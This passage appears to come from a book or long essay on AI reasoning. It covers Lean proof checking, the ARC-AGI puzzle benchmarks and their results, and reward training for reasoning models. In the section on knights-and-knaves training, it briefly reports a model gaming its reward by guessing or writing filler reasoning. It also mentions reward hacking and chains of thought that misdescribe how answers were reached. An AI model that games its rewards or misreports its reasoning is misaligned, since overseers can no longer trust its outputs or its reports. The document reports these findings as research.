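$$\zeta(s)=0,\;\; s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\;\; s\neq 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Mathematicians already knew about the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Experts had vetted the statement, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge. Two separate programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly.

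Small slips are easy to make in less familiar statements. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone will notice this kind of slip when they try to prove the theorem and fail. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *a* to be both positive and equal to 0, no numbers would meet the condition, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

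The classification of simple groups is vulnerable to this second kind of error. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, which define most of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no definition describes the wrong group, because that mistake would probably leave a real simple group off the list and make the theorem false. But if a definition accidentally let in extra groups, the theorem would claim less than it should, and its proof could still pass the checker.

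Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't include a proof of the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the kernel had accepted the whole result.

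Checking definitions takes people who understand both Lean and the subject, and they can't keep up with models that write a million lines a day. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. People also can't necessarily learn from a valid proof. This is partly why Buzzard is continuing his own project on Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude had formalised the older proof, but he had promised his funders a document in which people could explore the modern one.

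## Puzzles whose rules are new each time: the ARC tests

A proof checker relies on rules of inference that people have settled in advance. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019, the solver has to work out the rule for each puzzle. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

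### Guessing a rule and applying it

An invented miniature puzzle shows what this involves. The numbers stand for colours, and 0 is an empty cell:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&2&0&0\\2&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{bmatrix}4&0&0&0\\0&0&3&0\\0&0&3&3\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&4&0\\0&0&4&4\end{bmatrix}$$

In the first pair, the shape on the left takes the colour of the one on the right, which disappears. "Keep the left-hand shape" would explain this, but the second pair rules it out, because there the left-hand shape is the one that disappears. "Keep the larger shape and give it the colour of the smaller one" fits both pairs. Applied to a new grid, it gives

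$$\begin{bmatrix}5&5&5&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&6\end{bmatrix}\to\begin{bmatrix}6&6&6&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Ruling out a candidate rule and applying the one that remains are both deduction, but thinking of candidates is not. The two example pairs also don't prove the rule. "Repaint the L-shaped object" fits both pairs too, but gives no answer for a straight line. A solver therefore has to judge which rule is more natural, and sound inference rules alone can't do that.

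Real puzzles have grids of up to 30×30 cells and ten colours. Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule so that programmers could not code the rules in advance. Each puzzle comes with only a handful of examples, far too few to train a network in the usual way. The organisers keep some puzzles hidden so that nobody can memorise the answers.

He also limited what a solver needs to know. The solver may assume that objects hold together, persist and affect one another by contact, and that some of them pursue goals. It may count and compare small numbers, and use simple geometry such as lines, symmetry, rotation, and inside versus outside. No puzzle requires language or facts about the world. Because people and machines can start with roughly the same relevant knowledge, their scores come closer to Chollet's measure of intelligence, which compares skill with the knowledge and experience behind it.

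The ARC tests use several sets of puzzles, and scores on different sets are not strictly comparable. Anyone can see the public sets. ARC Prize tests companies' models on a semi-private set and reserves a private set for contest entries that run offline.

### Operations written by hand

The first method that worked is much like classical planning. A programmer writes a list of operations, such as "find the separate shapes" or "pick the largest", and a computer tries combinations until one reproduces every example. The miniature puzzle would take about four operations: find the shapes, pick the largest, paint it the colour of the smallest, and delete the smallest. With 100 operations to choose from, a computer can try all 100 million four-step programs, but not all 10²⁰ ten-step ones.

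Johan Wind won the first public contest in 2020 with a program of this kind, which solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Together, that year's entries solved about half. Search had solved more puzzles than the designers wanted, and in March 2025 ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, and that most of its puzzles combine two or more rules.

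Wind's program scored 17% on the semi-private puzzles of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 had filtered out puzzles that such programs were good at, which weakens this drop as evidence against hand-written operations. But a similar drop can occur within ARC-AGI-1. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver that uses a language of operations made for these puzzles. It solved 13.5% of the public training puzzles and 3.5% of the public evaluation puzzles. People also find the evaluation puzzles harder, but their scores fall by a much smaller proportion. A study of 1,729 crowdworkers, cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, found average scores of 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the evaluation puzzles.

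### Programs written by a model, and networks trained during the test

A language model can write programs in an ordinary programming language, so nobody has to choose the operations. People still supply the interpreter that runs each program and a check that compares its output with the puzzle's examples. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the main results. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle and scored 43.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for $40,000, or about $400 a puzzle. Six months later Jeremy Berman reached 53.6% for about $29 a puzzle by having a model repeatedly revise the most successful programs.

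On ARC-AGI-2, Eric Pang's system built up a library of reusable programs and scored 26.0% for about $4 a puzzle. Berman scored 29.4% for about $30 a puzzle, after switching from Python programs to English instructions. The method depends heavily on the model that writes the programs or instructions. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work on ARC-AGI-2 that ended with a score of 1.67%, or two puzzles out of 120.

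Other researchers trained a network further on each puzzle during the test, rather than using programs. They turned the few examples into many by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours, then hid one output at a time and trained the network to predict it. The network then filled in the real test grid. NVARC, a system by two NVIDIA researchers, combined this method with earlier training on a large collection of artificial puzzles. It won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

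Some of these networks are trained from scratch. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer on the public puzzles in an hour and a half on one graphics card, with the test answers hidden. The 67 cents covered the whole test. The network has a separate list of adjustable numbers for each puzzle, which can record what is specific to that puzzle's rule, and it shares all its other parameters across puzzles. The same network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, which had learned hard Sudoku, also dropped, from about 45% on the first test to 8% on the second. The drop between the two tests was therefore not limited to systems with hand-written operations.

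### Reasoning models

In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning could beat the test only if it was combined with a search for programs. Two months later, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Chollet suggested that o3 might be searching through chains of thought much as other systems search through programs. If so, it had learned to do this without anyone writing a list of grid operations for it.

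The price then fell quickly. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this model, released in July 2026, scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents a puzzle. That is slightly higher than o3's best score, for less than a fifty-thousandth of the cost.

ARC-AGI-2 at first defeated reasoning models as well. In mid-2025, none of the models that ARC Prize listed scored above 8.6%. Progress since then has been fast:

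| System | Method | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (mid-2025) | Reasoning model | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 (mid-2025) | Reasoning model | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Pang (September 2025) | Model writes programs | 26.0% | about $4 |
| Berman (September 2025) | Model writes instructions | 29.4% | about $30 |
| NVARC (November 2025) | Network trained during the test | 24.0% (private set) | $0.20 |
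| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | Reasoning model | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July 2026) | Reasoning model | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The contest entries overtook most of these within a year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on December 4, 2026, with 91.25% on the private set, and that three other teams passed 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

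*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, in which several copies of an open-source language model independently write and test programs, while another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. ARC Prize had designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist a blind search through programs, but searching worked very well with a much better model choosing which programs to try. Knoop and Chollet were therefore right that combining language models with program search was promising, though reasoning models had also made great progress without it.

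### AlexNot: symbols without a network

Case and Danger took the opposite approach in 2026 and asked how far a system could get with no neural network at all. Their program, AlexNot, looks for the program that best compresses the examples. It weighs two things, which amount roughly to

$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the program} + \text{length of the corrections it needs}$$

In the miniature puzzle, a program that stored both output grids would need no corrections, but it would be long and useless on a new grid. The rule "paint the larger shape the colour of the smaller one" also needs no corrections, and it is much shorter. This preference for short programs gives AlexNot a way to choose between rules that all fit the examples, which sound inference rules do not provide.

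AlexNot searches for short programs by altering promising ones and keeping the best. Hand-written pattern-matchers, which draw on the basic knowledge that Chollet allows, guide the search. People wrote both the operations and the search control, and the resulting programs are readable by people.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%). Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035, while NVARC cost over 5,000 times as much. It is easier to do well on the public set than on the private one, since developers can look at the public puzzles while they work. Even so, few people had expected a program without a neural network to do much better than Wind's operations, which had scored 1.6% on the hidden puzzles.

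Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's 27.64% on the 2025 contest's public leaderboard is a closer comparison than its 24.03%, which came from different puzzles. If the leaderboard's puzzles have not changed since 2025, AlexNot added about four points, or five puzzles out of 120. If AlexNot alone also solves about 16 of these hidden puzzles, NVARC must already have been solving most of those 16. The gain is evidence that the two systems fail on partly different puzzles, but it is small, and differences in hardware or luck could account for some of it.

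By late 2026 the combination was far behind the best systems. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard without AlexNot. Case and Danger's result matters more for efficiency. AlexNot needed no training on the web and almost no computing power, while DeepSeek's model needed web training and substantial computing power before it could solve its first puzzle for 4 cents. Case and Danger do not argue for a return to purely symbolic AI.

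AlexNot's search for short explanations has also had some success outside grids, though it took a separate version of the program. That version, AlexNot-ODE, rediscovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse and noisy measurements. Case and Danger offer only a design sketch for ARC-AGI-3, the newest test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64×64 cells and chooses from up to seven actions, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. According to *Schema* (2026), each public game has six to ten increasingly complex levels. Operations that turn one grid into another are of little use by themselves, because the player also has to discover the goal and plan a route to it.

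The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first try. A system gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The score measures the speed of learning within a game more directly than the earlier tests did, but leaves out whatever the system learned before the game began.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that it had risen to only 7.78% by July, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the difficulty came from limits on what a model could remember. OpenAI (2026) explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official test software discarded the model's earlier reasoning as it played. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and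 condensed long histories, the same model's score tripled.

ARC Prize now reports results both ways. In its standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the other, software suited to each company's model also preserves its reasoning:

| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
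| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The others come from Faisal and were current in December 2026. Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000. The run with its reasoning preserved was both cheaper and better because it needed fewer actions. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

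ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played. Astra wrote down the workings of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. Nobody had given it a language for this. It is one of the clearest examples so far of what Browning and LeCun had predicted, that networks could learn to use symbols without a hand-written module for it.

Other systems are designed to make weaker models do the same thing. Schema, built by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The second score is somewhat inflated because when a game went badly, the researchers reran it with more reasoning and kept the better score. But several other systems that build and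 test a program of the game also score above 95% on the public set. Here people supplied a procedure but no knowledge of any particular game, which is much closer to AlphaZero's tree search than to Wind's list of grid operations.

Contest entries, which run offline on limited hardware, have also come a long way. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

### Does practice spoil the test?

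Chollet always intended systems to get some practice, and he published training puzzles to teach them the basic knowledge. Developers have gone much further. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and NVARC's designers produced artificial ones in bulk. In late 2025, ARC Prize found that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the right colour for each number in its reasoning, even though the test gives models the grids as numbers and never mentions colours. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

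None of this reveals the rules of the hidden puzzles, so a system must still work them out to score well. But practice can teach it what kinds of rule to expect, which is much of the difficulty. Results on newer versions of the test support the suspicion that high scores came partly from such practice. The o3 preview scored 75% or more on ARC-AGI-1, but the released o3 scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, models that had done well on the earlier grid puzzles scored almost nothing. Some of these drops have other causes, such as harder puzzles, a weaker release version of o3 and test software that discarded reasoning. Still, a person who had mastered the first test would do much better than this on the next.

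AI systems have also closed the gap faster on each new test. It took five years on ARC-AGI-1, until o3, less than two on ARC-AGI-2, and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. More practice on similar games may explain part of the last jump, but outsiders can't tell how much. Astra's results are hard to attribute to memorised games, though, because ARC Prize (2026) keeps the test games hidden.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) measured a different kind of practice, in which a model plays a long series of puzzles and can keep what it learns. With one of the methods tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro used 37% less effort on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had already seen, and 13% less on ARC-AGI-3 games, than a copy whose memory was wiped. It used no less effort than the copy on puzzles and games held back from the series.

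## Training on problems with checkable answers: does the reasoning transfer?

Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming problems because a short program can check the answers. If learned reasoning is as general as its supporters expect, this training should also improve the models' performance in subjects they were not trained on. Researchers test this by training a model on one kind of problem and comparing its scores on another kind before and after.

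### How a marked puzzle changes a model

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

If Oliver is a knight, his statement is true, so Zoey is a knave. If he is a knave, his statement is false, and since he is not a knight, it can be false only if Zoey is a knave. Zoey is a knave either way, so her statement is false and Oliver is a knight.

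To train a language model on this puzzle, researchers have it write several attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A hand-written program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In the method DeepSeek used, the size of the push depends on

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

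where the standard deviation measures how much the rewards differ. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts are right, each of them gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has more influence. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

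With two people there are only four possible answers, so guessing would get about four of the 16 attempts right, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a valid deduction. Xie and colleagues saw their model exploit such weaknesses early on. It skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or filled the space for its reasoning with phrases like "thinking process here". They kept adding rules about the format of the response until these tricks no longer earned a reward. Guessing also succeeds less often on larger puzzles, since eight people allow 256 possible answers.

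### What DeepSeek's model learned without worked solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues describe the best-known use of this method, DeepSeek's, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). They started from a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but has had no further training. They rewarded it for right answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and for using the required format. They left out worked solutions at this stage because they thought human examples might keep the model from finding better methods.

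The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved during training from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. As training went on, its chains of thought grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches. During one algebra problem it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait" and went back to the original equation. The researchers had not rewarded these habits directly. The habits presumably spread because attempts that contained them reached the right answer more often.

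R1-Zero still had a great deal of human reasoning to draw on. Its base model had been trained on an enormous amount of text, including worked solutions, and could already solve some of the AIME problems. The reward training was also long, running for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more stages of training for the main release, DeepSeek-R1.

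### From logic puzzles to mathematics

R1-Zero was trained on mathematics and then tested on mathematics, so its AIME score provides little evidence about transfer. Xie and colleagues ran a better experiment, training a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven people each. Its average score on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight people, a size it had never trained on, its score rose from 1% to 67%. Small networks trained only on Sudoku had performed much worse when the puzzle size changed.

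Although its reward training had included no mathematics, the model also made relative gains of 125% on AIME problems and 38% on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. A relative gain of 125% would raise a score of 4% to only 9%, so the result is better evidence that something transferred than that a lot did.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SynLogic*, used a wider range of puzzles, with 35 tasks including Sudoku, ciphers and Minesweeper. They report absolute scores for a model with 32 billion parameters:

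| Version of the model | BBEH (varied reasoning) | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.3% | 4.5% | 68.6% | 45.0% |
| Base model after logic training | 25.5% | 19.6% | 82.0% | 57.5% |
| Standard version trained to follow instructions | 17.5% | 10.0% | 82.2% | 57.5% |

The logic training clearly helped with mathematics, but on two of the three tests the standard version did just as well without it. So some of the gain may come from learning to answer a question properly, which a base model often fails to do, rather than from learning logic. The two subjects also overlap, since several of the "logic" tasks are arithmetic puzzles.

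A second comparison shows more clearly how much logic adds. Liu and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and programming, and another on those subjects plus logic, for the same number of steps. The model trained on logic as well scored 10 points higher on BBEH, but only about 1 point higher on AIME and on a programming test, and 2 points higher on graduate-level science questions. Logic puzzles were evidently a weak substitute for training on the subject itself, though adding them didn't lower any of these scores.

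Training on one kind of problem can raise or lower a model's scores on other kinds. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on one category of problem at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithms, such as sorting and searching, raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on logic raised its score on graph problems from 20% to 29% but slightly lowered its score on games. Training on either algebra or games lowered its score on ARC-style puzzles from 6.5% to about 4%.

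The strangest result is that training on games raised the model's algebra score from 24% to 46%, yet in a related experiment such training raised its score on a game it had not practised from 0% to only 3.3%. The model seems to have gained too little general skill at games for that skill to explain the improvement in algebra. It may instead have learned to write longer answers or to format them the way the marking program expected.

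*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a short period of reward training mostly taught a model the required format. When the researchers trained for 2,000 more steps, accuracy still rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, ignoring formatting mistakes. Researchers who study transfer after only brief training from a base model can therefore mistake better formatting for better reasoning.

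Transfer also depends on the subject of the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared domains by a statistical lower bound on accuracy. Training on mathematics improved the results in every other domain tested, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning, while training on the other domains left mathematics unchanged or made it worse. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that training on an even mixture of six domains gave better results in each domain than training on any single one. Developers who want general reasoning therefore have good reason to train on many subjects, although doing so also reduces how much the reasoning needs to transfer.

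### Learning from rewards and learning by imitation

A model can also learn to reason by imitating worked solutions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods using the same mathematics problems and the same base model, with 14 billion parameters. One copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. The other received only a reward for each right answer. Neither practised anything but mathematics:

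| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |

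The two copies were almost equally good at mathematics, science and planning. But the copy trained by imitation became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions and at common sense, while the copy trained with rewards improved or held steady at all three. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of the models that became good at mathematics did not improve in other subjects, and those trained with rewards transferred better than those trained by imitation.

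The likely reason is that reward training changes a model less. The model practises on text it wrote itself, so training mostly adjusts the probabilities of things it might have written anyway. In mathematics problems, the probabilities of connectives such as "but" and "so" changed most. Imitation training pushed the model towards another writer's text and also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found a similar difference in models trained to find counterexamples to false theorems. Their improvement on four other mathematics tests came with the reward stage, not the imitation stage before it.

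### Did the base model already know how?

If reward training changes a model so little, it may not teach the model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for this view. They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

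$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An invented test with two problems shows how this can change a comparison:

| | Success per attempt on problem A | Success per attempt on problem B | Average score with 1 attempt | Average score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training seems to have made the model four times as good when it gets one attempt. With 256 attempts, however, the untrained model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained model can no longer solve problem B.

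Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. As training went on, the score for a single attempt rose while the score for 256 attempts fell. Six training methods gave much the same result.

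A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models had solved. The base model produced at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes a similar check on 29 arithmetic problems that a small model got wrong on its standard attempt before training but solved afterward. The base version could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

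Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning. This fits well with Huan's results. Imitation brings in patterns from outside the model and can overwrite old abilities. Training with rewards selects among patterns the model already has, so it leaves most of the model's other abilities intact.

Critics of reward training can also cite a formal argument. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, reports a proof that no method of this kind can make progress if the base model never produces a right answer. That must be true for a set of problems if the model fails every attempt at them, but training on easier problems might teach it something that helps it solve the harder ones.

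Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the ten-step problem in 60% of single attempts. The solution is new for any practical purpose, even though the base model could already do each step.

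This evidently did not happen often in Yue's experiments, or the trained models would have kept their lead. However, the models were small by current standards, and some had little training. One of the programming models was trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training or better exploration might do more.

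*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses the objection directly. Its method finds problems just beyond what the model can solve and provides a teacher's guidance on a few of them. Some attempts then succeed, so rewards can reinforce whatever made them succeed. Scores for 256 attempts improved more consistently with this method than with ordinary reward training. This is evidence that training can extend what a model can solve, but the improvement began with a teacher's guidance rather than the model's own experience.

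Whether training sharpens existing abilities or adds new ones matters less to users than to theorists, because a user who asks a question once needs the first answer to be right. If the right answer is one of 256 that the base model gives, and no program can pick it out, the model's ability is of no use to that user. Outsiders also can't repeat Yue's experiment on the models that proved new theorems in 2026, because the companies have not released the base versions.

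### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Reasoning that has transferred should also work when a familiar problem changes slightly. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turned school arithmetic problems into templates so that a program could vary the names and numbers. Models of the time scored differently on different versions of the same problem, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered them most, by up to 65%. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

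Xie and colleagues made similar changes to their puzzles. In one version, Zoey says instead that she or Oliver is a knight. Oliver's statement still proves that she is a knave, so hers is false and both of them are knaves. A model that had memorised the original answer would get this wrong. The researchers measured memorisation by

$$\text{accuracy on training puzzles} \times (1 - \text{share of those still solved after a change})$$

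A model that solves 90% of its training puzzles, and still solves 80% of those after a change, has a memorisation score of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. When a model learned by imitating its own best solutions, this score rose quickly and accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. When a model was trained with rewards, accuracy on new puzzles rose much further, while the memorisation score hardly rose and sometimes fell.

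For recent models, the planning tests with random names are the best comparison. Changing the names lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance far less than it had lowered DeepSeek-R1's, so sensitivity to wording has shrunk a great deal, at least in planning.

Even a model that still answers correctly after such changes may not reach its answers by the steps it writes down. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes this part of the dispute. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory found that replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages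 a model to describe its reasoning faithfully. When a program checks only the final answer, the model gets the same reward whether its description is accurate or misleading.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that the written steps help a model recall something useful from its training, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory. He places this process between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the model reasons as a person would. He says the failures Apple's researchers reported in "The Illusion of Thinking" came from a quirk of training that models have not had since GPT-5.5. Bubeck's job gives him an interest in defending the models, but Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it interviewed agreed that failures in small open models may not occur in the newest ones.

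The experiments on written steps are good evidence that a chain of thought is an unreliable record of how a model reaches its answer. They are weaker evidence that the model doesn't reason, because it could make valid inferences internally and describe them badly. It is also hard to explain by recall alone why practice on knights-and-knaves puzzles should help with competition mathematics, or how a model could prove a theorem that nobody had proved before. Kambhampati can answer that the model combines familiar pieces, but a mathematician's proof also consists largely of familiar steps in a new order.

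How far a model's reasoning transfers may depend on which strategies it learns. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) classifies the strategies that models learn from rewards and reports that deliberately changing them greatly improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

### When no program can mark the answer

All these tests have checkable answers. There is much less evidence on open-ended work such as writing and advice, but Guo and colleagues provide some by testing DeepSeek's model after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded reasoning raised the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges replies to everyday requests, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. Later stages that trained the model on general material raised AlpacaEval to 87.6% and AIME to 79.8%. Skill at mathematics therefore transferred only weakly to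 everyday requests, and most of the improvement on those requests came from training on them directly.

For that training, DeepSeek scored replies with a second neural network, which was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies to estimate people's preferences. To limit reward hacking, the researchers used its rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They say that rewarding tasks like writing on a large scale is still an unsolved problem.

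According to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), most research on rewards for reasoning still both trains and tests models on checkable problems. Its own experiment combines checkable and open-ended questions with different types of reward to measure transfer in both directions. Until more such studies exist, the claim that practicing mathematics makes a model reason better about everything goes beyond the evidence.

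### The logic inside the marking program

The marking program is built-in logic. For knights and knaves, people wrote the program that generates the puzzles and works out who is lying. Liu and colleagues needed a separate checker for each of their 35 tasks, Stojanovski and colleagues wrote more than 100, and *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments that can each produce problems and check the answers. People are again writing logic one task at a time, as Cyc's developers did with their special reasoners.

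However, Cyc needs its reasoners whenever it answers a question, while a trained model no longer needs the program that marked its answers. *RLVE* gives the example of sorting a list. An ordinary program sorts faster and more reliably than any language model, so nobody needs the model's answer. The exercise is meant to teach habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and going back after a mistake, that may be useful where no program exists. The approach therefore depends on those habits transferring to other problems.

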